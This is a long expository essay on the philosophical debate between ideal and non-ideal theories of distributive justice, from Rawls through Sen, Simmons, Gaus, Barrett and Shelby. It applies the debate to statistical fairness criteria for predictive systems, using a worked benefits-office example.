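# Ideal and Non-Ideal Theories of Distributive Justice, and Whether Fairness Principles for Algorithms Should Be Workable Under Present Conditions

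## Background: Rawls's distinction and the fairness criteria used for algorithms

Distributive justice concerns how a society divides benefits and burdens among its members, such as income, wealth, rights, offices, schooling, taxes and risks. Philosophers disagree about which division is just. They also disagree about how to find out, and that dispute has intensified since the mid-2000s. Some begin with ideal theory, working out what a perfectly just society would be like. Others prefer non-ideal theory, starting from societies in which many people ignore the demands of justice and old wrongs still affect who has what. They ask what would be more just there, what to aim at, or how people may respond. The dispute has since reached the computer scientists and lawyers who must decide when a predictive system treats groups fairly. Courts, employers, hospitals and welfare offices use such systems,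 and the data behind them come from unequal societies.

The two terms come from the American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002), and most of the debate is still, one way or another, about him.

### Rawls's two principles

Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (first published in 1971), starts from the fact that people have a common interest in cooperating because they do better together than alone. They also come into conflict, since each wants a larger share of the proceeds. Principles of social justice are meant to settle this conflict by assigning rights and duties and fixing the proper shares.

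Rawls applies these principles to what he calls the basic structure, meaning a society's political constitution and its main economic and social arrangements, taken together as one scheme. His examples include competitive markets, the legal protection of free thought, and the monogamous family. He singles out these institutions because they affect what people can expect from life before anyone has done anything to earn it. A child of rich parents starts with different prospects from a child of poor parents, and neither child's merit can justify the difference.

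To find the principles he uses a thought experiment, the original position. Imagine people who must agree, once and for all, on the basic terms of their society, and who do so behind a "veil of ignorance". None of them knows their own class, talents or idea of a good life, so none can bend the terms in their own favour. Rawls argues that they would settle on two principles. He reworded them over the years; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* gives the last version, from 2001, which in plain words comes to this:

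1. Every citizen has the same full set of basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and speech, the vote, and the protection of the rule of law.
2. Social and economic inequalities are acceptable only if (a) they go with positions that are open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and (b) they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Condition (b) is the "difference principle".

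Fair equality of opportunity requires more than a ban on discrimination. It requires that two people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever their parents earned. If talent and willingness are spread evenly across classes, about a quarter of the people in any occupation should come from the poorest quarter of families.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference principle with four imaginary economies, listing average incomes for the worst-off, middle and best-off groups. Everyone gets 10,000 in economy A. The three groups get 12,000, 30,000 and 80,000 in B; 30,000, 90,000 and 150,000 in C; and 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 in D. Under the difference principle, C is the most just because the worst-off group has more in C than in any other economy. D has by far the largest total income and a richer middle group than C,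 but its worst-off group gets 10,000 less.

Rawls ranks his principles, and their order matters as much as their content. Liberty comes first, then fair opportunity, then the difference principle, and no society may give up some of an earlier one to gain more of a later one. For example, a government may not exempt college students from a military draft on the grounds that educated civilians make the economy grow faster.

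### What Rawls means by ideal and non-ideal

Rawls's principles are for a society that does not exist. They belong to ideal theory, his name for the attempt to work out "what a perfectly just society would be like". Non-ideal theory is about how to deal with injustice, and includes punishment, just war, civil disobedience and revolution, compensation, and the weighing of one unjust institution against another. Rawls concedes that these are the urgent problems, the ones people face in everyday life, but he starts with ideal theory because he believes nothing else gives a systematic grasp of them.

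Rawls's non-ideal theory covers misfortune as well as wrongdoing. Children have less liberty than adults, for example, as an adjustment to a natural fact for which nobody is to blame. To illustrate wrongdoing, he imagines city-states that have always killed their prisoners of war and now agree by treaty to enslave them instead. Every citizen of these states risks capture, and the slavery is not hereditary. Rawls thinks the treaty could be an advance, because enslavement on these terms is less unjust than the killing it replaces. Someone asking only about a perfectly just society would have no reason to rank the two practices.

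Rawls does not draw a sharp line between ideal and non-ideal theory. He has ideal theory operate under "the fixed constraints of human life", but a page later he classifies limits on liberty that arise from the permanent conditions of human life as part of non-ideal theory. The parties in the original position chose the two principles, and their ranking, with favourable conditions in mind, and Rawls concedes that in a society without such conditions "it is possible that they no longer hold". He still treats the ranking as a rough guide there.

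### The assumptions one by one

Strict compliance is the assumption that (nearly) everyone accepts the principles of justice and acts on them. In the original position, the parties assume that people will follow whichever principles are chosen, and they work out the consequences on that basis. In the resulting society, which Rawls calls well-ordered, it is common knowledge that everyone accepts the same principles and that the main institutions generally satisfy them. The assumption rules out crime and aggressive war, but citizens may still be self-interested and make excessive demands on one another, though they share a standard for settling those demands. May (2021), in *Why Strict Compliance?*, points out that the assumption looks odd compared with ordinary rule-making, since nobody should argue for a tax code or a speed limit by assuming that everyone will obey it.

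Rawls's favourable conditions are those in which a society is not too poor, too technically limited or too divided to have just institutions. The assumption still allows moderate scarcity, without which people would have nothing to dispute. It excludes hardship so severe that, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, hunger overwhelms people's capacity for moral reasoning. Where conditions are not favourable, Rawls relaxes some of his demands. A society may have to forgo part of its political liberties or of fair opportunity for a time, provided the changes under way lead towards conditions in which everyone can enjoy them in full. Rawls says that unequal voting rights may have been a permissible adjustment in the eighteenth century, but that slavery, serfdom and religious intolerance certainly were not.

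Rawls also assumes a closed society, which has no dealings with other societies and which people enter only by birth and leave only by death. Migration, foreign trade and foreign debt therefore raise no questions of justice within the theory. He makes this assumption "for the time being" to simplify the problem, and conjectures that the remaining questions will be easier once there is a sound theory for the simple case. Strict compliance would make a society more just, other things being equal, but one can assume a closed society without thinking that closing a society would improve it.

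Rawls does not, however, assume away general facts about people and societies. The veil of ignorance hides particular facts about the parties, but they still know economics, how societies organise themselves, and "the laws of human psychology". It counts against a conception of justice if people living under institutions that satisfied it would still not come to want to act on it. The parties also consider what Rawls calls the strains of commitment, and will not enter an agreement that they could keep only with great difficulty. So even a theory that assumes strict compliance must propose principles that people are able to comply with, and its institutions must produce the motives that keep them complying.

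Rawls first derives his principles of justice as if nobody were envious, on the ground that envy tends to leave everyone worse off. He then checks whether a society governed by those principles would produce enough envy to destabilize it, and argues that it would not.

### Three disputes under one name

By 2012, philosophers had raised so many complaints under the heading of ideal theory that they were often arguing about different things. Valentini (2012), in *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory*, separated three contrasts that they had been treating as one.

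One distinction is between full and partial compliance. A theory that assumes full compliance can be used to identify people who fail to do their part, but it may not settle what the rest of us should do about them. Valentini takes three possible answers from the philosopher David Miller (do your fair share, do more, do less) and gives an example that seems to support each. Sandra is rich and lives in an unjust society. She works out how much she would have to give to end poverty if everyone else also gave their share. The others give nothing, and many people would think that she should give a lot more, since she could do so at little cost to herself. Hugh spends five hours a week campaigning for reform, which is his fair share. The campaign needs more people, and would gain little from Hugh working longer, so five hours may be enough. Jason could protest against the unjust jailing of an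 activist, but nobody will join him, and protesting alone would only bring him hostility. It is not obvious that he must do even his share. Valentini tentatively concludes that people ought to do what is reasonably within their power, and she says the main task for this part of the debate is to specify what "reasonably" means.

The contrast between utopian and realistic theory concerns how far a theory should take account of facts and feasibility, and Rawls has critics on both sides. The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought him too realistic. Cohen held that justice is a value that does not depend on any facts about human beings. In his view, facts become relevant later, when people weigh justice against other values and against what they can achieve, and so arrive at rules to live by, whereas Rawls's principles already take account of scarcity and limited altruism. The "political realists", who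 follow Bernard Williams and Raymond Geuss, find Rawls far too hopeful. They want theorists to attend to power and conflict and to put peace, security and order ahead of perfect justice. Jeremy Waldron, a friendlier critic, objects that Rawls's account leaves out a permanent feature of politics, which is that reasonable people disagree about justice itself.

Valentini illustrates the drawbacks of ideal and non-ideal theory with an example. Suppose that ideal justice requires the rich to give 60% of their income to the poor. Most of them will resist so large a demand, so the principle may have no effect. A theorist who takes their selfishness as given might instead prescribe 1%. Some people would pay that, but the rule would obscure how much they are doing wrong, because someone who follows it fully still gives 59 percentage points less than justice requires.

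The last contrast is between an end state and a transition. In a later book, *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls says that ideal theory sets a long-term goal and non-ideal theory concerns how to reach it, usually in gradual steps. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argues that people can tell which of two arrangements is more just without a picture of the goal. A. John Simmons, defending Rawls, replies that reformers cannot choose which steps to take without knowing the goal. Transitions also raise their own moral questions. The quickest way to a just society might lead through a civil war, and taking it would then be wrong however just the resulting society was.

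A theory can fall on different sides of the three contrasts at once. Rawls's own theory assumes full compliance, keeps human psychology more or less as it is, and describes an end state. A philosopher who rejects it as "too ideal" therefore says little without specifying which of the three is the problem. Valentini suggests that Rawlsians and realists are mostly answering different questions, since Rawlsians want a measure of how far a society falls short and realists want principles that would have some effect under present conditions. The 60% rule and the 1% rule seem to be related in this way. Her diagnosis helps less with the dispute over end states, because Sen and Simmons give opposite answers to the same question of whether reformers need an ideal.

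### Leaving things out and assuming things that are false

Every theory omits most of the world, so critics of ideal theory need a more precise complaint than that it is "too abstract". O'Neill (1989), in *Justice, Gender and International Boundaries*, distinguishes abstraction, which leaves something out, from idealisation, which assumes something false. An abstract principle makes no claim about the omitted feature, so it can apply whether or not the feature is present. An idealised principle depends on people or societies having a certain feature, and where they lack it "the reasoning simply does not apply".

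A welfare office's deadline for returning a form abstracts from language if the rule does not mention claimants' first language. The rule idealises if the deadline is fair only on the assumption that every claimant reads the official language fluently, and the justification for the deadline then fails for claimants who do not.

O'Neill accepts abstraction but objects to false assumptions that are called abstraction. Mathematicians, accountants and lawyers all rely on abstraction, and she thinks that principles of justice with a wide reach have to be abstract, with context considered when people apply them to cases. But theorists of justice often assume agents with information, consistency and powers of calculation that no human being has, and individuals and states far more independent of one another than real ones are. She grants that such assumptions make models easy to handle. Her objection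 is that an idealisation describes an enhanced version of somebody in particular. In the theories she has in mind, the idealised person resembles a man more than a woman, and the idealised state resembles a rich country more than a poor one. People and states that don't match the description then look defective, even though the fault is in the description.

O'Neill's example comes from Rawls, who needs the parties in the original position to care about later generations and so suggests thinking of them as heads or representatives of families. According to O'Neill, this does much more than leave out the parties' sex. It assumes that there is a just form of family, in which one member can justly speak for the others, but a theory of justice should have examined, among other things, whether families treat women justly.

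Some of Rawls's main assumptions are abstractions in O'Neill's sense, and others are idealisations. The veil of ignorance is an abstraction because it withholds facts about the parties without replacing them with false ones. Strict compliance is an idealisation because it is false of every society that has existed. The closed society is also an idealisation, though Rawls assumes it for convenience and does not suggest that it would be an improvement. Favourable conditions are harder to classify because they hold in some countries and not in others. Assuming them may be harmless in Norway but an idealisation in a country suffering a famine.

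### Fairness criteria for predictive systems

Rawls's two principles do not directly supply a rule for algorithms, because he limits them to basic institutions. He says they do not cover an official who is sharing out goods among particular people he knows, and that intuitions about the official's problem may be a poor guide to the design of a society. An office that decides whose file to check is doing roughly the same kind of administrative work as this official. The people who build and study predictive systems have therefore written their own fairness conditions.

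A fairness criterion is a formal condition that a system must meet to count as fair, and it usually requires some rate to be equal between groups. The philosopher Brian Hedden reviewed eleven statistical criteria in 2021, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, and researchers have also proposed other types, such as the requirement that similar people receive similar predictions. In *When the Ideal Does Not Compute*, a 2024 workshop paper, Sahlgren notes a likeness to Rawls in how developers use these criteria, both as a standard for judging a model and as the target it should reach.

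Most of the argument needs only three statistical criteria, which use the following notation. Let A be the group a person belongs to, 0 or 1. Let Y = 1 if the person's case has the feature in question, and Ŷ = 1 if the system flags the case, meaning it predicts that the case has the feature. A flagged case is a true positive if it has the feature and a false positive if it doesn't. An unflagged case is a false negative if it has the feature and a true negative if it doesn't. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom Y = 1.

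Demographic parity holds when the system flags an equal share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

The formula for demographic parity, which Sahlgren calls statistical parity, does not include Y, the truth about the cases. An office that picked a quarter of the files from each group at random would satisfy demographic parity but find errors only by chance.

Equalised odds brings the truth in. It holds when two rates are equal across groups. The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the system catches, or true positives divided by all cases with Y = 1. The false positive rate is the share of clean cases that the system wrongly flags, or false positives divided by all cases with Y = 0. In symbols,

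P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1), and
P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 1).

The false positive rate divides the number of false positives by the number of people who are actually negative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on algorithmic fairness at one point divides by the number of people the system flagged instead, which gives the false discovery rate, the share of flagged people who were flagged wrongly.

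Predictive parity runs in the opposite direction. It starts with the flagged cases and looks at how many of them really have the feature, a share known as precision (or positive predictive value), which has to be equal across groups:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 1).

Writers use this term differently. Sahlgren uses it for equal true positive rates, which is one of the two requirements of equalised odds. Others apply the condition to every score a system gives, so a "low risk" label must also mean the same thing in each group. Here the term means only equal precision among those flagged.

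Equalised odds and predictive parity are easy to confuse because both compare flags with the truth. A claimant who filled in every box correctly wants to know how often the system flags people like her. This is the false positive rate, one of the error rates that equalised odds requires to be equal across groups. An official with a flagged file wants to know how likely it is that something is wrong with it. This is precision, which predictive parity requires to be equal across groups. A system can satisfy one criterion without the other, and when base rates differ between groups and the system makes mistakes, it cannot satisfy both.

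### A benefits office with two districts

In a made-up example, a benefits office receives 1,000 claims from each of two districts, North and South. In North, 200 claims contain an error, and in South, 100 do, so the base rates are 20% and 10%. The office uses a model to flag claims for an official to check. In each district, the model catches 80% of the claims with errors, and half of the claims it flags contain an error.

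In North, the model catches 160 of the 200 errors. Half of its flags are correct, so it flags 320 claims, 160 of which contain no errors. In South, it catches 80 of the 100 errors and flags 160 claims, 80 of them wrongly.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Claims with an error | 200 | 100 |
| Claims flagged | 320 | 160 |
| Flagged, with an error | 160 | 80 |
| Flagged, but correct | 160 | 80 |
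| Errors missed | 40 | 20 |
| Correct and not flagged | 640 | 820 |

In O'Neill's terms, the example both abstracts and idealises. It abstracts by leaving out why North has twice as many errors; the figures would be the same whether the cause was a confusing form, a closed advice centre or carelessness. It idealises by assuming that somebody knows which of the 2,000 claims contain errors, whereas a real office would know this only for the claims it had checked.

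Predictive parity holds because half of the flags are correct in both North (160 of 320) and South (80 of 160). The error rate among unflagged claims is 5.9% in North and 2.4% in South, but predictive parity in the sense used here does not cover those claims.

Demographic parity fails, since the model flags 32% of North's claims and 16% of South's.

The model also fails equalised odds, although it meets one of the two conditions. The true positive rate is 80% in both North and South, but the false positive rate is higher in North. The model wrongly flags 160 of the 800 correct claims there (20%), compared with 80 of the 900 in South (8.9%).

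## The view that an account of the ideal comes first

In the benefits-office example, the model wrongly flags correct claims from North more than twice as often as correct claims from South. Whether this wrongs anybody in North depends on what a public office owes to the people who apply to it, which the figures do not show. A follower of Rawls would add that this obligation depends in turn on what citizens owe one another under just institutions. On this view, dealing with injustice in an orderly way requires working out the ideal first.

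Rawls held that only ideal theory gives a systematic grasp of urgent injustices. He adds in *The Law of Peoples* that without an ideal, non-ideal theory "lacks an objective, an aim". He thinks that if ideal theory is worth studying, it must be because the study of injustice requires it.

Rawls thinks people can see that slavery is unjust without a theory, and he treats that judgement as a fixed point that any acceptable theory has to respect. He expects philosophers to revise their principles and their judgements about cases in light of each other until the two fit together, a state he calls "reflective equilibrium". The ideal is supposed to help with harder cases, where people have no firm convictions or their convictions conflict.

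Compensation can be such a case. Suppose a city once barred black families from buying homes in its better districts, and their grandchildren now own far less than the grandchildren of the families who could buy. The city may not owe them the whole gap, because a just society might tax large inheritances so heavily that nobody's grandchildren would hold as much as the richer group does now. If so, part of the gap comes from the exclusion and calls for payment to those families. The rest comes from the rules of inheritance, which also put white children at a disadvantage if their grandparents rented. We can't separate the two parts without knowing what inheritance rules a just society would have.

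Matthew Adams defends Rawls's claim in *The Value of Ideal Theory* and distinguishes two kinds of ideal theory in Rawls's work. The first is a set of criteria for whether an institution is perfectly just, and Adams thinks it plausible that a systematic grasp of injustice requires them. The second is a method that relies on assumptions that are false of the actual world, such as strict compliance. The method needs its own defence, because someone could agree that an account of just shares comes first and still doubt that we should find it by imagining that everyone complies.

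### Why assume that everyone complies?

Simmons (2010), in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory*, complained that philosophers had paid little critical attention to Rawls's distinction, and that most of this attention was superficial or misguided. Hendrix (2010), in *Where Should We Expect Social Change in Non-Ideal Theory?*, quotes at length Simmons's argument that a fair comparison of principles requires assuming strict compliance. If two societies have different principles of justice and everyone follows them, any difference in how people fare must come from the principles. If both societies instead have a "normal" amount of disobedience, the difference may come from the disobedience. It is also unclear what amount would be normal under principles that nobody has tried.

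Medical researchers make a similar choice. They can learn what a drug does by studying patients who took it, but to learn what will happen if doctors prescribe it, they must also count the patients who don't take it. Simmons gives a good reason for studying what principles do when people follow them. He gives no reason to ignore noncompliance, which can make a principle a poor choice, just as a drug is a poor one to prescribe if its side effects make most patients stop taking it.

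The philosopher David Schmidtz presses this point. *The False Promise of Ideal Guidance on the Target View* (Carroll 2016) quotes him as saying that in choosing a principle we are choosing "a compliance problem we can live with". The principle partly determines how many people comply, so a theorist cannot choose it now and think about compliance later. Rawls partly answers this, because the parties in his original position reject principles that people could not come to follow. (G. A. Cohen and David Estlund think even this concedes too much to human weakness.) But people may widely evade a principle that they could have followed, and a theorist who assumes strict compliance will miss how widely they do so.

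Another reason for the assumption, according to Adams, is that it helps separate distributive justice from retributive justice, the justice of punishment. If there are no offenders, the only question left is who should have what.

May defends strict compliance on different grounds, based on what people are entitled to demand of each other. He contrasts two firms. In one, the workers set the rules of their joint work and answer to each other for keeping them. In the other, managers set the rules and the workers answer only to the managers. The managed firm may run smoothly, but a worker there has no standing, simply as a colleague, to insist that the others do their part. May thinks Rawls's just society resembles the workers' firm on a very large scale. Its principles settle what citizens are entitled to demand of one another, and he argues that rules with this role have to be designed on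 the assumption that people will comply.

A shared flat shows why that might be so. Four flatmates need 12 hours of cleaning a month, and one of them, Tom, never cleans. A rota based on a correct prediction of everyone's behaviour would give four hours to each of the others and none to Tom. Tom would then be keeping to the rota, and the others would have no grounds for complaint. They can say he has failed to do his part only because his fair share is three hours, a figure they reach by supposing that all four will clean.

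Schmidtz's objection has less force against May's defence, since the flatmates can work out a fair share of the cleaning without forecasting who will do it. May's defence also doesn't require anyone to treat full compliance as a goal. Ingrid Robeyns, whom May quotes, compares the ideal to a "Paradise Island" that people dream of reaching, although nobody has been there and the maps are rough. On May's account, assuming strict compliance would make sense even if there were no such ideal to reach.

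### Benchmark, target and gauge

People who say that the ideal comes first may have any of three uses for it in mind. The philosopher Jacob Barrett, mostly a critic of ideal theory, distinguished them in a 2026 survey of the debate. As a benchmark, the ideal is a standard for judging which of two imperfect societies is more just. As a target, it is what reformers should aim for in the long run. As a gauge, it helps people judge which responses to injustice are permissible, for instance whether they may break the law.

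An ideal that works as a benchmark for judging institutions may not work as a target for reform. Rawls's closed society may be a harmless simplification in a benchmark for one country's institutions, but Barrett remarks that only a rabid isolationist would want reformers to aim for it. Full compliance makes sense as a standard of perfection but is doubtful as a goal. A benchmark can consist of abstract principles, whereas reformers with a target need some idea of the institutions that would put those principles into effect.

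The case for using the ideal as a target does not depend on the disputed claim that a society is more just the closer it comes to the ideal. Reformers might still need the ideal to choose a direction, even if they could rank societies without it.

### Simmons and the highest peak

Simmons defends the ideal as a target. On his reading of Rawls, two kinds of obstacle stand between a society and the ideal. Some are misfortunes for which people may not be to blame, such as severe poverty or an inherited political culture. Others are deliberate refusals to do what justice requires. Hendrix points out that the two are usually mixed, because many people who block reform believe they are entitled to pursue their interests by any legal means.

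A policy for getting past these obstacles must be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to succeed. Reformers should also deal with more grievous injustices before less grievous ones. Simmons leaves permissibility and grievousness to philosophers, but the other judgements call for economists, political scientists and psychologists, and all of them require detailed knowledge of the society. Hendrix notes that neither Simmons nor Rawls says very precisely how far a permissible policy may go against people's legitimate interests.

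Simmons takes "likely to succeed" to refer to success as part of a strategy for eliminating all of a society's injustices. Ending one conspicuous injustice is therefore not enough to pass the test, and a policy can pass even if it makes matters worse for a while.

Amartya Sen had argued that climbers can compare Kilimanjaro with Mount McKinley without knowing that Everest is the highest mountain. Simmons replies that to take up non-ideal theory without an ideal is "simply to dive blind". Sen's comparison doesn't help climbers who want to reach the highest summit. For them, the higher of two small peaks is the better choice only if both lie on equally feasible routes to the highest. They can set out for the Himalayas and choose between Everest and K2 when they get to India, but they need to know roughly where the serious candidates are.

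Carroll draws the comparison as a diagram, with possible societies side by side along the bottom and their justice as height. Here are invented scores for five neighbouring societies:

| Society | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice score | 7 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 9 |

Suppose a country is at B and can move only one step at a time. Its neighbours, A and C, are both better than B, and A is the better of the two. A reformer who only compares these options moves to A and stays there, since the way to anything higher leads back down through B. If the reformer knows about E, they can move to C, accept a small loss at D, and then reach E, which has a value of 9.

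If justice had a single peak, comparison would be enough, because every step up would lead towards the top. Carroll doubts that it has one, and cites a calculation by the social scientist Scott Page. Fourteen items with different scores can be arranged in a row in 87,178,291,200 orders. Only 8,192 of these, fewer than one in ten million, have a single peak, because the lowest item must be at one end of the row, the next lowest at one end of the remaining places, and so on, which gives 13 choices between two places (2¹³).

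The calculation treats every order as equally likely, which is surely wrong for societies. Countries with similar institutions probably tend to be similarly just, which would make the landscape much smoother. But one valley in the wrong place is enough for Simmons's argument, even if the landscape is otherwise fairly smooth.

Barrett rejects the target but describes two ways such valleys arise. Reforms that are good separately can be bad together. For example, generous welfare programmes and open borders might each make a country more just, but some people fear that the programmes could not survive open borders. Reforms can also be good together even though making one first prevents the other, as would happen if opening the borders destroyed public support for the welfare state before it was built. These fears may be mistaken about immigration, but reforms do interact, and Barrett thinks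 philosophers who prefer to solve immediate problems have often paid too little attention to the long run.

### Finding a peak that may move

In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), Gerald Gaus argues that the ruggedness of the landscape is a reason against using the ideal as a target. If institutions interact in complicated ways, reformers would benefit from knowing where the highest peak is, but those same interactions make them unlikely to find it.

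People who agree on principles of justice can still disagree about which institutions would satisfy them. Barrett imagines three committed followers of Rawls. One thinks that free markets and philanthropy would best satisfy Rawls's two principles, another favours a capitalist welfare state, and the third believes that only socialism would satisfy them. They will therefore disagree about whether nationalising health care is a step towards the ideal. Carroll notes that Rawls himself named two systems that would meet his principles, a "property-owning democracy" and a liberal democratic form of socialism.

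Reformers also need to know which institutions are feasible. In *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, Wiens (2014) models the limits of feasibility on the production possibility frontier in economics, which marks the most that an economy can produce with its resources. For institutions that no society has tried, these limits are not well known. The route to such institutions is also uncertain, because opponents respond to each reform and new technology changes what is possible. Gaus cites forecasting research, associated with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which even very good forecasters do little better than chance on social questions much more than ten years ahead.

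This matters because pursuing the target can require sacrifices. Suppose a government can have a certain gain in justice of 2 now, or give it up for a chance of gaining 10 later. On average, the sacrifice is worth making only if that chance is above 20%. If success takes four steps, each with a 60% chance of going to plan, the overall chance is about 13%, and the government should take the 2. If each step has a 70% chance, the overall chance is about 24%, and the sacrifice is worth making. So Gaus's objection is strong against plans for an economy unlike any that exists, but much weaker against a reform that several neighbouring countries have already carried through.

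Gaus and Keith Hankins raised a further difficulty about disagreement. To locate a peak, people need standards of justice, and they need to judge which features of a society matter, how to score those features, which societies resemble each other, and how far apart they are. Gaus and Hankins argue that even if people disagree only about distance, the disagreement will spread to the rest. People who share one outlook may all settle on a minor peak. Differing outlooks make it more likely that somebody will spot the highest peak, but the others will not recognise it. Carroll thinks that agreement fails even earlier, over the standards of justice themselves. This is a serious problem for a society that wants a common target, but less so for a party or movement, which can have a target that its opponents reject.

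Even a correctly chosen target may change before it is reached. Karl Popper objected in the 1940s that if the aim changes considerably along the way, the steps already taken may lead away from the new one, and a change of course runs the same risk again. People may change their minds about justice, or new circumstances may alter which institutions serve it best. An American in 1800 who wanted a republic of small independent farmers was aiming at a society that industry would soon make impossible. Some steps are also hard to undo, so reformers may be unable to turn toward the new target.

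### A provisional ideal, or none

Defenders of this view mostly reply that they never promised a complete account of the ideal. Amy Berg argued in 2019 for "incomplete" ideal theory, which describes only some features of a just society. Others add that the description can be a best guess that reformers revise as they learn, so the possibility of error is no reason to give it up.

Barrett thinks that a partial ideal is harder to work out than it looks. Everyone knows without ideal theory that a just society would contain no slavery, because slavery is a terrible injustice that societies can abolish. The less obvious features of a just society depend on one another. For instance, if no society can completely abolish inherited disadvantage, the best one available may need affirmative action permanently, even though it may seem that a just society would have no disadvantage to make up for.

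Barrett answers that admitting an ideal is provisional does not make it sensible to pursue. A traveller who expects the destination to change should hesitate to give up much to get closer to the present one.

Barrett's alternative is to make a society better at improving, in whatever direction improvement turns out to lie. When reformers choose between policies, they should consider how much they would learn from each and how easily they could reverse it. They can keep options open by giving laws expiry dates or adopting a constitution that lets regions try different arrangements, and they lose options when they forbid amendments or set up a programme that creates a powerful group with an interest in keeping it. Barrett admits that knowledge and flexibility can also serve bad ends, so he wants institutions that keep the reforms that work and leave the others open to change.

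This can mean choosing something that is certainly not ideal. Barrett compares a doctor with two drugs. The first has a small chance of curing the patient completely, but will probably do nothing for the disease and cause serious side effects. The second cannot cure the patient but will very likely help a lot. The doctor should usually prescribe the second drug. Similarly, a country whose regions experiment will always contain some regions with unjust institutions, but it may still become more just over time than a country that uses one design everywhere.

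The argument is persuasive about large sacrifices, but more of Simmons's view still stands than Barrett's tone suggests. People can learn from experiments only if they can tell good results from bad ones, so they need standards of justice, even if they do not need a picture of the perfect society. Some choices also cannot be tried out first. A country writing its first constitution, or deciding whether to break up a large state, needs some view of where it wants to be in fifty years. Barrett himself lets judgements about the ideal decide between policies that are otherwise about equal, and he accepts that imagining a just society can suggest new solutions.

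Hendrix proposed a compromise in 2010. He accepts that a reformer's idea of improvement may logically depend on some implicit ideal, but he does not think the ideal has to be worked out first. Because power relations in an unjust society may distort everyone's judgement, including that of philosophers, he suggests beginning with the injustices that people already know how to reduce.

### How far protesters may go

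Rawls's account of civil disobedience is the best-known case in which the ideal seems to serve as a measure of existing societies. He defines civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or policy. He discusses it for a "nearly just" society, a constitutional democracy whose citizens broadly accept the principles of justice and whose institutions more or less satisfy them. Protesters there may break the law but may not use violence, whereas in a deeply unjust society militant resistance may be legitimate. What protesters may do therefore appears to depend on how far their society is from the ideal, and nobody can judge that distance without knowing what the ideal is.

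Barrett's "ideal shift test" is meant to show that a society's distance from the ideal does not matter in itself. That distance can grow because a citizen discovers that her society is worse than she thought, for example that it contains slavery. It can also grow because she adopts a higher ideal, for example by coming to think that people's prospects may justly depend only on their choices, and not also on their talents. If distance decided what protesters may do, both changes would count in the same way. But the discovery of slavery might well make violence permissible, whereas a new opinion about talent hardly seems to, when no fact about the society has changed.

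Barrett has another explanation for Rawls's rule. Peaceful protest is possible in a constitutional democracy and often works, while violence there rarely achieves enough to justify the harm. Someone who rejected Rawls's ideal entirely could accept the rule for that reason.

Barrett offers the test tentatively, and its range is limited. Both ideals in the example are egalitarian and imply that much the same things are unjust. A libertarian who becomes an egalitarian starts to see as unjust some poverty that had looked like the innocent result of free exchange, and may come to think that the poor are entitled to resist it. Barrett allows for such cases but thinks the new ideal matters in them because it has changed the citizen's view of which injustices exist.

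### Tommie Shelby on ghetto poverty

The American philosopher Tommie Shelby applied Rawls's theory to a present injustice in *Dark Ghettos* (2016), a book about poor, segregated black neighbourhoods in American cities. *A Theory of Injustice for Truly Disadvantaged Blacks*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, explains that Shelby treats injustices as deviations from ideal principles and adopts Rawls's idea of a non-ideal theory that supplies principles for responding to them. Some deviations are minor enough for citizens to put up with, but slavery and Jim Crow, the South's system of legal segregation, clearly were not. People have no obligation to submit to institutions that exceed the limits of tolerable injustice.

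Shelby begins his account of the ghetto with the basic structure of society, whereas other discussions often begin with residents' conduct, such as why some turn down low-paid work or break the law. In his view, citizens owe it to each other to work and obey the law largely because they all benefit from a fair scheme of cooperation. If schools, housing and the labour market deny some of them a fair chance, the others have a weaker claim to their work and obedience, and refusing a demeaning job can be justified. Duties that do not depend on the scheme, such as the duty not to be cruel, still hold, so residents still may not terrorise their neighbours.

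Shelby can make this argument without knowing which economic system would best satisfy Rawls's principles a century from now, so the objections to the target do little to weaken it. He needs an account of fair terms between citizens, which is the use for ideal theory that May describes. It is less certain that he needs an account of perfectly fair terms. Many ghetto schools fall below any plausible standard of opportunity, so a modest standard is enough to condemn them. A fuller theory would help more with borderline cases, where it is unclear whether a neighbourhood's disadvantages are bad enough to release anyone from an obligation.

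The philosopher Charles Mills, who had attacked ideal theory as an ideology, admired Shelby's book but doubted that Shelby could base it on Rawls's theory. In *Dark Mores*, Mills (2019) argues that Rawls's own restrictions on the scope of his theory are an obstacle. Rawls worked out his principles for a well-ordered society, and the United States, with its history of slavery and segregation, has never been one. Rawls's non-ideal theory leaves room for a project like Shelby's, but he wrote very little of it. Shelby therefore has to show that principles chosen for a well-ordered society still bind people in a society that is not well-ordered.

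## The view that theory should start from actual injustice

Shelby would not face this difficulty if he began with the ghetto itself and asked what is wrong there, what causes it and who should put it right. Amartya Sen, Charles Mills and Elizabeth Anderson all recommend starting from actual injustice, though for different reasons. Sen thinks people can choose well between real options without knowing what a perfectly just society would look like. Mills thinks philosophers who focus on a perfect society hide oppression, and so help those who gain from it. Anderson offers a procedure for moving from a complaint to a remedy, and has applied it to racial segregation in the United States.

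### Sen on comparing real options

Sen is an economist, and much of his earlier work was on famine and poverty. He observes that Gandhi, Martin Luther King and the Parisians who stormed the Bastille wanted to end particular injustices that they could see and that people had the power to end, not to make the world perfectly just. According to a critical reply by the philosopher Riley, Sen concluded in a 2006 article that political philosophers should stop asking what a just society is. *The Idea of Justice* (Sen 2009) sets out the comparative theory that he wanted instead.

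Sen calls the approach he rejects "transcendental institutionalism", and Rawls is his chief example. The approach is transcendental because it looks for an arrangement that no other could surpass, and institutionalist because it describes that arrangement mainly by its institutions. In Valentini's summary, Sen claims that a picture of perfect justice is neither necessary nor sufficient for judging which of two arrangements is more just.

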